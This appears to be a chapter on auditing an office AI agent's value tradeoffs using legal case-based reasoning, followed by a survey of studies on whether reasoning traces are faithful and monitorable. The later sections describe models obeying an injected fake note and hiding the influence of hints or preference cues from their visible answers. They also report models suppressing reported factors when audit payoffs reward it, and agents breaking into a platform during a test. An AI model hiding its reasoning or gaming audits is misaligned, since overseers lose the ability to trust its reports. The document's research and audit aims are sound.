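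These principles are hard to apply to an agent's own decisions. All its runs have the same rank, and a later decision is not better just because it came later. An agent that cannot access its earlier decisions makes every decision in ignorance of precedent, so the exception for such decisions would remove every case from the case base. Rank becomes useful once people with authority over the agent start to approve or overrule its decisions.

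### What a contradiction in the log may mean

The auditor should run both requests again before concluding that the agent treats danger and confidence inconsistently. If an agent discloses in 90% of runs of the same request, two runs will differ 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. A log with a hundred such pairs would contain about 18 contradictions even if the agent weighed the factors the same way throughout.

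Models can contradict themselves even when no values are at stake. *Time as Structure* (2026) tested language models with six linked questions about legal deadlines, including when the deadline fell, how many days late a claim was, and whether it was in time. GPT-5.4 contradicted itself in four of seven cases when it received the questions separately, and in none when it received them together. The sample is tiny, but differing priorities cannot explain the contradictions, because arithmetic and definitions determined which answers were compatible. Consistent answers could also be wrong, as with the small model Gemma 4 E4B, which never contradicted itself when it received the questions together but reached the right verdict in only two of the seven cases.

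If the contradiction persists across repeated runs, the auditor should check the factors. Perhaps the neighbour wrote from an address that the agent could not confirm, and the annotator missed this. The factors would then be {d1, w1, w2}, and the agent may have withheld because of w2, as in c3. Rigoni warns that coding cases by hand lets a modeller rig the result. A fresh annotator should therefore recode both requests, along with some uncontroversial ones, without knowing which pair is in dispute.

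The recorded reason may also be wrong. If danger was enough in c1 only because the head of security was asking, the reason was d1 and d3 together, and c4 contradicts no earlier decision. Courts sometimes narrow a precedent by adding facts to its reason that the original court did not rely on. Mullins shows that if they may always do this, the reason model collapses into the result model, because any reason can grow until it includes every factor that favored the winning side. Mullins would treat such narrowing as a limited form of overruling, not as ordinary distinguishing. An auditor should also limit corrections, changing a recorded reason only on evidence from new runs and keeping the old entry. Here, if the agent consistently refuses in repeated runs of {d1, w1}, d1 alone was not enough.

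The evidence may instead show that either of two factors would have been enough alone. Prakken mentions an extension by Rigoni that lets a case have more than one rule, so the auditor can record each factor as a separate reason.

A contradiction can also reveal a consideration missing from the list. The head of security could arrange protection for the employee, while the neighbour might not be able to help even with the address. "The requester can act on the danger" would then be a new factor for disclosure, present in c1 and absent from c4. Because an auditor could explain away any contradiction by inventing a factor, the auditor should apply the new one to every case and test it with a neighbour who can help and one who cannot.

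Finally, the agent's priorities may have changed, perhaps because the developer updated the model or the company told the agent to be stricter about confidences. Most contradictions should then be between a decision made before a certain date and one made after it. The auditor can check this directly by rerunning c1 on the current version. If the agent now withholds the address, the auditor should start a new case base from the date of the change, and the company should ask whether anyone intended the change. If nothing changed and the agent still decides the two requests differently with the same recorded factors and reasons, the auditor should report the contradiction as a finding about the agent.

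## Relating factors to values

In case c3, the office agent withheld a threatened employee's address because it could not verify who was asking. The case ranks w2 (unverified requester) above d1 (safety at risk). An auditor might be tempted to report that the agent puts security above safety, but the decision supports only a narrower claim about one kind of doubt and one kind of danger. To reach a conclusion about values, the auditor has to assume which value each factor serves. One possible assignment is this:

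| Factor | Favours | Value |
|---|---|---|
| d1: someone's safety is at risk | Disclosure | Safety |
| d2: the person has consented | Disclosure | Autonomy |
| d3: the requester has an official role | Disclosure | Service to colleagues |
| w1: given in confidence | Withholding | Trust |
| w2: the requester is unverified | Withholding | Security |
| w3: the information concerns health | Withholding | Privacy |

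Priorities among factors can be consistent even when the corresponding priorities among values are not. In the four decisions that no set of weights could reproduce, the agent disclosed in {d1, w1} and {d2, w3} but withheld in {d1, w3} and {d2, w1}. No two of these decisions conflict as priorities among factors. Translated into values, however, they put safety above trust, trust above autonomy, autonomy above privacy, and privacy above safety. Because this ranking is circular, either the table relating factors to values is wrong or the agent has no fixed ranking of these values.

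Auditors still have good reason to try translating factors into values, because a priority between two values applies to every factor that serves them, not just to one pair of factors.

### How precedents reveal value preferences

HYPO compares disputes by their dimensions but does not record why a dimension matters. In 1993 Donald Berman and Carole Hafner called purpose the missing link in this kind of reasoning. As Verheij (2016) recounts in *Formalizing value-guided argumentation for ethical systems design*, they emphasised that a court often promotes one social value at the expense of another. A program that compares only dimensions cannot explain such a choice or extend it to a dispute with different facts.

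Their best-known examples are old cases about hunted animals. In one, Keeble lured ducks to his pond to catch and sell, and Hickeringill maliciously scared them away. Keeble won, although he had not yet caught the ducks. In another, Young, a commercial fisherman, had almost closed his net when Hitchens, another fisherman, slipped through the gap and took the fish, and the court ruled for Hitchens.

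Trevor Bench-Capon and Giovanni Sartor turned the idea into a method by recording each factor with the party it favours and the value it promotes. In *Argument Schemes for Reasoning with Legal Cases Using Values*, Bench-Capon, Prakken and colleagues apply this method to these disputes. Lack of possession favours the defendant and promotes legal clarity, because possession is an easy test of ownership. Earning a living favours whichever party is doing so and promotes economic activity. Keeble's victory therefore shows that economic activity outranks legal clarity. Young could cite Keeble's case, but Hitchens was earning a living too. Economic activity then supports both sides and cancels out, so Hitchens wins on legal clarity.

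Bench-Capon and Sartor call the result a theory. It has five parts: the selected cases, the selected factors, rules linking factors to outcomes, preferences between rules, and preferences between values. Bench-Capon, Atkinson and Chorley, in *Persuasion and Value in Legal Argument*, describe the steps for building one. For the office agent, an auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Include c1 with the factors d1 and w1. This adds two rules, "if d1, disclose" and "if w1, withhold".
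2. Both rules apply to c1 and the agent disclosed, so the d1 rule takes priority over the w1 rule.
3. The d1 rule serves safety and the w1 rule serves trust, so safety is preferred to trust.
4. Apply this value preference to any other pair of rules that serve the same two values.

The same steps applied to c2 put security above service, and applied to c3 they put security above safety.

The method also allows preferences that no case supports, which its inventors call arbitrary. CATE, a tool for building theories by hand, labels the origin of each preference between rules and warns the user if a new preference would contradict an old one. An auditor should keep similar labels, so that readers can separate what the agent decided from what the auditor assumed. A companion program, AGATHA, builds theories automatically by having two simulated parties take turns citing and distinguishing cases.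 Another, ETHEL, scores the theories. It penalises arbitrary preferences and measures explanatory power as

100 × (cases decided correctly + ½ × cases left undecided) / all cases.

Together the two programs produced better theories than people had built by hand, with an accuracy above 90%. ETHEL favours theories that explain the background cases, so this figure probably reflects how well the theories fit those cases more than how well they predict new ones.

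Most requests involve several values on each side, so the auditor also needs a way to compare sets of values. In *Argument Schemes*, Bench-Capon, Prakken and their co-authors discuss two simple methods. The first ignores values common to both sides and lets the most important remaining value decide. The second counts the values on each side and uses importance only to break ties. In {d1, d3, w2}, the most important value is security, so the agent should withhold under the first method. Counting gives the opposite answer, because safety and service outnumber security.

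If the most important value decides, cases c1 to c3 settle 16 of the 49 situations with factors on both sides, up from 12 under the reason model. The four additional situations contain d1, d3 and w2 but not d2. If the auditor assigns w3 to trust instead of privacy, because employees trust the company to guard their medical details, the number rises to 24. Safety then outranks w3 as well as w1, and the theory requires disclosure in {d1, w3}. These eight additional situations are settled by changing one entry in a table, without any new decision by the agent, so the auditor should test the agent on {d1, w3} before relying on the added coverage.

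### Attack and defence between arguments

A ranking of values still has to be connected to the arguments in a particular dispute. The usual starting point is the argumentation framework, which Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995 and which already served for the witness puzzles. It takes no account of what the arguments say. The main definitions are short:

- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another.
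- A set S defends an argument x if, for every argument that attacks x, some member of S attacks that attacker.
- A conflict-free set that defends all its members is admissible. If nothing can be added without losing this property, it is a preferred extension.
- The grounded extension is the cautious choice, which the procedure for the witness puzzles builds up from the arguments that nothing attacks.

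The request in c3, {d1, w1, w2}, gives rise to three arguments:

- A: disclose the address, because she is in danger (safety).
- B: withhold it, because she gave it in confidence (trust).
- C: withhold it, because the requester is unverified (security).

The agent cannot both disclose and withhold, so A and B attack each other, and so do A and C. Every argument has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty. The preferred extensions are {A} and {B, C}. The framework identifies these as two defensible positions but gives no basis for choosing between them.

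Bench-Capon's value-based version supplies one. It gives each argument x a value, val(x), and describes an audience by the order in which it ranks the values. For a given audience,

x defeats y exactly when x attacks y and the audience does not prefer val(y) to val(x).

An attack fails if the audience prefers the attacked argument's value to the attacking argument's. Otherwise it succeeds, even if the two values are the same or the audience has no preference between them. Once the auditor has deleted the failed attacks, Dung's definitions apply as before.

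Cases c1 and c3 gave the order security, safety, trust. The table shows what happens under that order and with security and safety swapped.

| | Security > safety > trust | Safety > security > trust |
|---|---|---|
| A attacks B | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| B attacks A | Fails | Fails |
| A attacks C | Fails | Succeeds |
| C attacks A | Succeeds | Fails |
| Arguments that stand | B and C | A |
| Decision | Withhold | Disclose |

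Under the original order, nothing defeats C, so it stands. C defeats A, the only argument that defeats B, so B stands too. B stands even though trust ranks last, so the auditor should not treat this result as evidence that confidentiality influenced the agent. After the swap, A defeats both other arguments and stands alone. Of the six possible orders of the three values, A stands in the two that put safety first, and B and C stand in the other four.

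This calculation explains c3 but does not test the ranking, because the preference for security over safety came from c3. Testing the ranking requires another factor that serves security. For instance, the head of security, whose identity the agent has confirmed, might ask it to send the address to an account outside the company. If security outranks safety in general, the agent should withhold the address here too.

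Some arguments stand whatever the order of values. Bench-Capon, Atkinson and Chorley find this in the dispute between the two fishermen, where four arguments attack one another in a circle:

1. Young did not possess the fish (clear law). This attacks argument 2.
2. The competition was unfair (economic activity). This attacks argument 3.
3. Hitchens was competing with Young (economic activity). This attacks argument 4.
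4. Young's efforts were about to succeed, which gave him a claim to the fish (clear law). This attacks argument 1.

If clear law ranks higher, the attack on argument 4 fails. If economic activity ranks higher, the attack on argument 2 fails. Either way, arguments 2 and 4 stand, and Young should have won. He lost because of a further argument, that the legislature and not the courts should regulate competition. This adds a new value, which must rank above economic activity for Hitchens to win. An auditor may likewise find a decision that no ranking of the listed values can produce. The most likely explanation is that an argument or a value is missing.

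### Weights learned from past cases

An order of values takes no account of how much is at stake. The legal theorist Robert Alexy proposed a formula that does. When principles i and j conflict, the weight of i relative to j is

W_ij = (I_i × W_i × R_i) / (I_j × W_j × R_j).

Here W is the general importance of a principle, I is how seriously the decision would interfere with it, and R is how reliable the factual assumptions are. Principle i prevails if the result is above 1. Suppose safety has W = 4 and security has W = 2, and sending the address to an unverified person would certainly interfere with security (I = 3, R = 1). If there is only a vague rumour of a threat, with I = 1 and R = 0.5 for safety, the result is (1 × 4 × 0.5) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 0.33, so security prevails. If the threat is specific and credible, with I = 4 and R = 1 for safety, the result is 16 / 6 = 2.7, so safety prevails.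 With these invented numbers, one agent could sensibly decide both ways without changing its values.

In *Modeling Purposive Legal Argumentation and Case Outcome Prediction Using Argument Schemes*, Grabmair (2016) built a similar program, VJAP, that learns the numbers from cases. VJAP uses CATO's trade secrets factors and four values: the plaintiff's property interest, the plaintiff's interest in confidentiality, fair competition, and the public's freedom to use public information. A factor can affect several values. For example, taking no security measures weakens the plaintiff's claim to both property and confidentiality. VJAP has 55 weights for these effects, each between 0 and 0.99.

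For every dispute, VJAP builds a graph of arguments from the top down. The top node is the claim that the defendant misappropriated a trade secret. Below it are the legal issues, then arguments that the effects favouring one side outweigh those favouring the other, and then comparisons with precedents. The weights determine how much confidence VJAP assigns to the lowest nodes. VJAP uses formulas to pass this confidence upwards, and predicts a win for the plaintiff if the top node has a confidence above 0.5. During training, it randomly changes one weight at a time and keeps the change if its predictions are at least as accurate as before. It occasionally accepts worse weights so that the search does not get stuck.

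VJAP looks for precedents with the same value tradeoff, even if their factors differ. In one dispute, it generated the argument that the plaintiff's information was not valuable enough to protect because it concerned customers and suppliers. It cited a precedent in which the information could have been learned by reverse engineering. Both facts weakened the plaintiff's property interest and strengthened the public's interest in using the information, and in both disputes the plaintiff's unique product counted in its favor. The program also generated the plaintiff's likely reply that its information, unlike the precedent's, could not be learned by reverse engineering.

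Grabmair tested VJAP on 121 disputes with factors on both sides. Plaintiffs had won 74 of them. The first column of results comes from predicting each case after training on the other 120. The second comes from dividing the cases into five groups and predicting each group after training on the other four.

| Method | One case left out | Five groups |
|---|---|---|
| VJAP, citing only earlier cases | 84.3% | 82.1% |
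| VJAP, citing any training case | 79.3% | 77.9% |
| VJAP without precedents | 71.1% | 71.5% |
| VJAP, weighing only within each issue | 69.4% | 69.1% |
| Plain sum of the weights on each side | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| Naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| Decision tree | 77.7% | 83.5% |
| IBP, as Grabmair rebuilt it | 81.0% | 72.5% |
| Always predicting the plaintiff | 61.2% | 61.2% |

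In the first column, the best version of VJAP and naive Bayes each predicted 102 of the 121 cases correctly, and the plain sum predicted 97. Grabmair ran no significance tests, because the collection was small and not randomly sampled. Nine of the cases had also guided the program's development. These results suggest that a program can produce readable arguments without losing much accuracy, but they give no reason to think that an argument graph predicts better than simple statistics. The low score for weighing only within each issue suggests that strength on one issue can make up for weakness on another, which an auditor would miss by analysing each issue separately.

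The learned weights are less reliable than the predictions. Grabmair compared the weights from 121 training runs on nearly identical sets of cases. The weight for how far a noncompetition agreement protects confidentiality was spread almost evenly across the whole range. Other weights were more stable. For example, the weight for how far a lack of security measures weakens a property interest tended to be high. An auditor who fits weights to an agent's decisions should repeat the fit many times and report only the weights that stay roughly the same.

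### Choosing between an ordering and weights

An ordering and a set of weights sometimes describe the same preferences. In *Correct Grounded Reasoning with Presumptive Arguments*, Verheij proves that numbers can represent preferences over a finite list of mutually exclusive cases if and only if every two cases can be compared, with ties allowed, and the preferences contain no cycles.

Adding the numbers together requires more. Verheij proves that sums agree with the ranking if the number v for each case satisfies

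v > (α + 1) × (the sum of the numbers for all less preferred cases),

where α is the size of the largest group of tied cases. Without ties α is 1, so the numbers 9, 3 and 1 will do, since 3 > 2 × 1 and 9 > 2 × (3 + 1). A conclusion then follows from a premise, according to the ranking, exactly when it holds in more than 1/(α + 1) of the total weight of the cases where the premise is true. Verheij uses the example of a driver choosing between speed and safety. If driving fast has the number 9, driving safely 3 and not driving 1, then speed accounts for 9/12 = 75% of the weight of driving. This is above one half, as it should be for someone who prefers speed.

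Values in the same request are not mutually exclusive, but a similar spacing works for them. If security, safety and service have the weights 4, 2 and 1, security outweighs the other two together, and the weights always agree with letting the most important value decide. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, the order is unchanged, but safety and service together outweigh security by 5 to 4. An ordering that lets the most important value decide cannot represent two weaker reasons outweighing a stronger one. If the agent withholds in {d1, w2} and {d3, w2} but discloses in {d1, d3, w2}, the auditor needs weights or some other way of combining values.

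Experiments with CATE found that theories explained the cases better when values had different weights, so a plain ordering may often be too coarse. But weights can imply comparisons that the evidence does not support. Cases c1 to c3 do not compare autonomy with any other value, and an ordering can leave it unranked. Any weight for autonomy would rank it against every other value, and a reader could not tell which of those comparisons came from decisions.

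Orderings also need less data than weights. If each of the six office factors has a different value, nine situations with one factor on each side compare every value for disclosure with every value for withholding. At 20 runs each, this takes 180 runs. If the answers do not form a cycle, the ordering predicts the other 40 situations with factors on both sides, so the auditor can test it on those. Fitting weights also requires combinations of factors, because one-to-one comparisons show which of two weights is larger but not by how much. Running all 49 situations takes 980 runs, which is still feasible. VJAP, by contrast, had to estimate its 55 weights from about 120 cases. But a longer list of factors does not always require many more precedents. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2022) point out in *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* that each issue has only a few factors, so a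 few leading cases can settle the preferences it needs.

An ordering of values is also easier to dispute than a set of numerical weights. An employee who reads that the agent put security above safety can cite a case in which it did the opposite, or argue that the company should not accept that priority. *Persuasion and Value in Legal Argument* lists sixteen questions for challenging an argument about what to do. One is whether another action would promote the same value. The employee in c3 could point out that the agent might have telephoned the head of security on a known number, which would have served both safety and security. Arguing that a weight should be 0.58 instead of 0.62 is much harder, especially as changing it may alter many other decisions.

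Some philosophers also object to the idea of measuring reasons. Trudy Govier holds that "outweighing" is a metaphor and that we cannot literally subtract the strength of one reason from another, according to *Wellman And Govier On Weighing Considerations In Conductive Pro And Contra Arguments* (2010). Carl Wellman rejects the image of a balance scale because it suggests that everyone would read the same result. This objection has less force against an audit, where weights summarise what an agent tends to do and need not measure how good its reasons are. But it does count against telling an employee that the agent was right because the weights favoured its decision.

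An auditor should probably start with an ordering, then fit weights to the same decisions as a check. If the weights predict new decisions clearly better than the ordering does, the ordering is too simple and the auditor should report this. A language model that scores each argument could also supply the weights, as in some hybrid designs.

### Disputes over which value a factor serves

All these methods rely on the table that assigns factors to values, and those assignments are open to dispute. Zurek and Wyner, in *Towards a Formal Framework for Motivated Argumentation and the Roots of Conflict*, observe that such models attach a value to a whole argument and not to its parts, so the label may hide a disagreement about which part matters. Verheij (2013), in *Arguments About Values*, gives an example from Dutch politics. The largest liberal party fiercely defended tax relief on mortgage interest,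 apparently because it lowers taxes for people with high incomes. Yet one might expect a free-market liberal to oppose the relief because it inflates house prices. Both positions appeal to liberal values, but they differ on which value the policy promotes.

The office agent's c3 is open to the same kind of dispute. The table assigns w2 to security, but the unverified sender might be the person who threatened the employee, in which case withholding the address protects her. Argument C would then promote safety, as A does. Attacks between arguments with the same value always succeed, so A and C would defeat each other. The ranking would then settle the request, in favour of withholding, only if trust ranked above safety, but c1 put safety first. The decision is the same under either reading, but a report that "the agent ranks security above an employee's safety" would alarm the company, whereas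 a report that "the agent judged that withholding was safer" might reassure it.

The auditor can test some of these assignments. If the agent withheld the address because the sender might be an attacker, verification should matter less when the danger is an illness. The auditor could replace the threat with a message that the employee has collapsed where she is staying and needs an ambulance. The safety reading of w2 becomes more plausible if the agent now sends the address, and the security reading becomes more plausible if it still withholds it. The test is imperfect because a medical emergency may also seem more urgent than a threat.

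Verheij's remedy is to treat "this argument promotes this value" as a claim that people can support or attack like any other. A reader could then dispute that C promotes security without disputing C itself. In his system, a preference between values is also a claim, which attacks the statement that one argument attacks another. The record becomes larger, but readers can at least see the contestable assumptions.

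The word "value" also has a fairly broad meaning. Bench-Capon, Atkinson and Chorley acknowledge that in their own models it covers legal principles such as clarity, behaviour that the law wants to encourage, and moral positions such as humaneness. Two careful people could easily list different values for an office agent, so they should assign factors to values separately and without seeing the agent's decisions. The auditor can then recompute the ranking under each version. If safety outranks trust in both, the auditor can report that as a finding about values. If a preference appears in only one, the auditor should report the priority between factors and leave its interpretation open.

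## What the agent's own reasoning text reveals

An auditor cannot tell from the record of c3 whether the office agent withheld the address for the company's security or for the employee's safety. The auditor could also read what the agent wrote before it replied. If the reasoning trace contains the sentence "the sender might be the person who threatened her", the auditor has evidence for the safety explanation without running the agent again.

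The obvious alternative to a formal account is the agent's reasoning trace. The agent already writes one for every decision, so producing it takes no extra work, whereas cases c1 to c3 settle only 12 of the 49 situations that involve a tradeoff. In the trace, the agent also names considerations in ordinary words, sometimes including ones that nobody put on the list of factors. If auditors could trust traces, they would have much less reason to code cases.

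However, auditors may not receive the raw trace. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from the summary a provider may release instead and from the explanation an interface shows to users. A summary can omit hedges and changes of mind, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

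A company might want an agent's reasoning trace to explain a refusal, or only to warn that the agent is about to leak something. Li and colleagues argue that these uses need separate evidence. They call a reasoning step faithful if it reflects the computation behind the output, meaning that the model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it runs) encode the step's content and that this encoding helps cause the output. They call a behaviour monitorable if a particular monitor, such as a person or another model, detects it in new cases more accurately than a simple baseline does.

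Their two experiments show how a trace can have one of these properties without another. In one, DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in code. Suppressing a pattern of activation associated with identifying a flaw changed its verdict in 15 of 59 tasks, compared with 5 to 11 for random patterns. This is modest evidence that the stated reasoning was connected to the answer. A jury of three OpenAI models then graded each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect, with access to the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer. The jury chose the right grade 42% of the time, while always choosing "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. Two people agreed moderately well on the grades (a kappa of 0.56), so the analyses could be graded with some consistency. The jury's poor accuracy is therefore weak evidence about whether the traces were faithful.

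In the other experiment, the prompt claimed that an expert endorsed a wrong answer to a factual question. GPT-5.4 read the traces and answers and correctly identified whether the model had switched to the expert's answer in all 22 test cases, but a rule using only the final answer did equally well. Most traces (73%) mentioned the expert, yet seven attempts to locate the expert's influence inside the model failed, so nobody could check whether the traces described that influence accurately.

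Li and colleagues propose that anyone making a claim about traces should list the links the claim depends on, from model to trace to output to monitor, and mark each as supported, unsupported or assumed. The claim that the office agent "withheld because it could not verify the sender" depends on the link from model to trace, while the claim that "reading the traces will catch leaks" depends on the link to the monitor. A company could have good evidence for the second claim and none for the first.

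### Changing the authority that a model cites

Judges and office agents both justify decisions by naming a rule. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) tested whether a model's verdict depends on the legal authority it names, using seven open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The prompt required each model to reason step by step and name the test, statute, precedent or clause it relied on. The researchers then kept the facts fixed, replaced the authority, and checked whether the verdict changed.

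In one illustration, prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters. The model decides whether this violates Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. It then decides whether the same facts violate Article 3, which prohibits torture. A model that applies the articles should find a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3.

| Material | What the researchers changed | Verdicts that changed |
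|---|---|---|
| European human rights cases | Article of the Convention | 31.0–58.6% |
| US Supreme Court opinions | Area of law the model was asked about | 30.0–76.7% |
| Non-disclosure agreements | Contractual obligation | 43.3–50.0% |
| US precedents (choice of five holdings) | Name of the cited case | 0.0–21.7% |

Each model answered about thirty cases, and the models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their answers. When a model names the authority in almost every answer, we cannot use those mentions to tell which verdicts depended on it.

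The verdict rates are harder to interpret because two articles can lead to the same verdict on the same facts, so an unchanged verdict may be right. For the contracts, Sadhu and colleagues therefore also examined separately the twelve cases per model where the correct answers differed. Verdicts changed in 50.0% to 66.7% of them. Even in these cases, a model that reads the clause but makes mistakes will sometimes give the same verdict twice. If it is right 70% of the time on each version and its errors are independent, its verdict will change in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases. The result therefore fits a model that reads the clause but makes mistakes about as well as one that often ignores the clause.

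The authority had some effect. In the human rights cases, swapping the article changed more verdicts for every model tested than rewording the question without changing its meaning, which changed only 13.8% to 23.3%. The figures for US precedents may be low because the researchers replaced only the name of the case and left the surrounding text in place, which may have contained everything the model needed.

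The models were also open to manipulation. Sadhu and colleagues added a fake "registry note" to the facts, telling the model to find a violation. Five models did so in 73.3% to 96.4% of cases, though they would have found a violation in many of these without the note. The note changed a model's earlier verdict in 18.5% to 41.4% of cases.

An auditor can run a similar test on the office agent. If its traces cite the company's confidentiality policy, the auditor can remove the policy from the agent's instructions and repeat the request. If the agent still refuses, the policy was not necessary for the refusal, though the agent may have considered it the first time.

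### Influences that the text leaves out

An office agent gets most of its facts from mail, calendars and documents, and its reasoning traces may be less informative about these sources than about the user's own words. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models on 5,100 samples. The questions had two defensible sides, such as whether a county board should vote to resettle Afghan refugees. Nearly every sample also contained a cue about which side the user preferred, either in the user's message or in a tool result. Some cues were plain summaries, and others were raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

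Another model judged whether the answer took the user's side and whether the trace stated a decision to tailor it. The share of answers that followed the preference without such a statement is

U = F × (1 − V),

where F is the share of answers that follow the preference and V is the share of those whose traces state the decision. If half the answers follow the preference and 60% of their traces say so, U is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%.

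U was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for cues from tools on all 15 models. The cue had the same wording in both places, so its content cannot explain the gap. The decision also appeared in traces less often when the model had to infer the preference. Some answers probably matched the preference by coincidence, which would make U too high, but there is no obvious reason this would happen more often with tools.

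Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source, but this did not reliably narrow the gap. It narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because more answers silently followed preferences in the user's own message.

A consideration that appears in the trace may be missing from the reply. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open-weight models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases, the model gave the answer the hint suggested. Young searched the thinking text and the visible answer separately for words related to the hint.

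| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
| Both | 32.4% |
| Neither | 11.8% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |

The share of cases with the words only in the thinking text ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. The share also varied with the type of hint. When models followed a professor's hint, they mentioned the professor in both texts in 58.8% of cases. When the hint was improperly obtained information, the words appeared only in the thinking text in 62.7% of the cases where models followed it.

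Keyword searches miss paraphrases, and Young's list included ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which could turn up by chance in thousands of words of reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* found, with almost the same cases, that the choice of method can also change the result. Even so, the gap between the two texts is probably too large to be explained by the method alone. An employee who sees only the office agent's reply may therefore miss reasons that appear in the trace.

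### Reports about several factors at once

Most value tradeoffs involve several considerations, so a trace can be right about one and wrong about another. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) distinguishes omissions, where the trace leaves out something that influenced the answer, from false attributions, where it credits something that did not. In c3, the trace might omit the unverified sender, or it might cite the employee's confidence even though the agent would have withheld the address without it.

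Venkateshwar Reddy Jambula's *FACET: Measuring attribution faithfulness in multi-factor LLM reasoning* (2026) applied this kind of test to American tort cases, which concern compensation for harm. As Sadhu and colleagues summarise it, the study changed the facts of a case and checked whether the model revised its account of which factors mattered. Models did so for moderately canonical factors but not for highly canonical ones. They may repeat what textbooks treat as important, whatever the facts. An office agent might similarly cite confidentiality in every refusal because refusals usually mention it.

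*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B which of several documents would change its decision most if removed. The researchers then removed each document in turn and measured the change in the model's probability of answering yes. The model picked the right document on only 26% of 200 questions, and guessing among four documents would score 25%. Llama-3.1-70B is an older model, but the test takes little enough compute to repeat on any agent that exposes its probabilities. If an agent doesn't expose them, auditors can estimate them from repeated runs.

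Checking every factor in every trace would be expensive, and an auditor may be tempted to check only those the agent calls important. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, show why this can backfire. Suppose an agent reports an importance p between 0 and 1 for each factor. The auditor replaces the factor n times and records D, the share of replacements that change the answer. The agent then loses (p − D)² points for each factor checked. If Δ is the true probability that a replacement changes the answer, the expected loss is

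(p − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/n.

The last term is sampling noise, which lowers the score even when the report is honest. If unverified requests have a true influence of 0.5 and the auditor makes three replacements, an honest report loses 0.5 × 0.5 / 3 = 0.083 points on average. When the chance of a check depends on the reported importance, an agent that reports zero for everything is never checked and loses no points.

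An auditor of any agent needs to test some factors chosen without regard to the agent's reasoning trace, because testing only the factors that the trace mentions can never reveal an omission. These checks also counter an agent's incentive to leave factors out. When Zhang and colleagues spelled out the payoffs to five commercial models, the models switched almost completely between honest reporting and suppression as the payoff rule changed. This incentive matters mainly if a developer trains or rewards an agent for its audit score.

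### Reasoning written before and after a decision

It also matters whether the agent writes its reasoning before or after it decides. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. The models either reasoned before deciding or explained their decision afterward. Another model classified their reasons as concerned with outcomes, such as saving more lives, or with duties and rules, such as protecting the vulnerable.

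The researchers subtracted the share of duty-based reasons from the share of outcome-based ones. The difference averaged 0.05 when models reasoned first and 0.23 when they explained afterwards, so later explanations relied more on outcomes. The decisions also changed, scoring 0.79 when models reasoned first and 0.64 when they decided first, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 means always saving the larger group. Some of the change in reasons may therefore reflect the different decisions the models had to justify.

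Across models, reasons written beforehand also correlated more strongly than reasons written afterward with how often the model saved the larger group. Samway and colleagues take this as a sign that earlier reasoning is more faithful, but note that the correlation does not establish causation. An auditor should therefore rely more on the text the office agent wrote before replying than on an explanation requested the next day. But if the agent normally acts without reasoning, asking it to reason first may change the decision under study.

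### What developers publish

Most of these tests used open-weight models, whose raw traces are easy to obtain. A company whose agent runs on a closed model depends more on the model developer's reports. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) compares what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose on five indicators. All three report fully on how much monitoring improves with access to traces, but only partly on the other four: the readability of traces, their faithfulness, the share of harmful behaviour that monitors catch, and outsiders' access to raw traces and details of the model's design.

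None of them publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Davies and Bearman explain that no single test is enough, because traces can mislead in different ways. A trace may rationalise an answer the model had already reached, which researchers can reveal by planting hints. The model may need to write the text to reach its answer even though the words do not describe the computation, so researchers alter or delete parts of the text and see whether performance drops. A model could also hide information in its choice of words, which paraphrasing the trace should disrupt.

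A good result for one model may not hold for its successor. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, although Argon's traces remained legible and informative. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its internal tests, but the results suggest that it is becoming less common in more powerful models. An auditor should repeat any test of the office agent's traces whenever the underlying model changes.

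### The usefulness of imperfect traces

Defenders of traces can reply that these tests demand too much. A short text cannot describe everything that happens in a large network, and people also leave things out when they explain themselves. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed a hint test were faithful by other measures.

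Traces are also useful for monitoring. Davies and Bearman report that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July 2026, OpenAI said its trace monitoring would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. In Young's data, the thinking text contained hint-related words in 87.8% of cases, while the visible answer did in only 32.8%, so someone who can read the thinking text would miss far less.

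Reading the reasoning trace helps less in other settings. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna estimate from transcripts whether an answer followed the user's preference. Its score was how often it ranked an answer that followed the preference above one that didn't, so chance is 0.5. With the trace, it scored 0.71 to 0.73. The trace added 0.01 to 0.02 when the cue was in the user's message and no detectable amount when the cue came from a tool. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained 0.02 to 0.03 in every setting.

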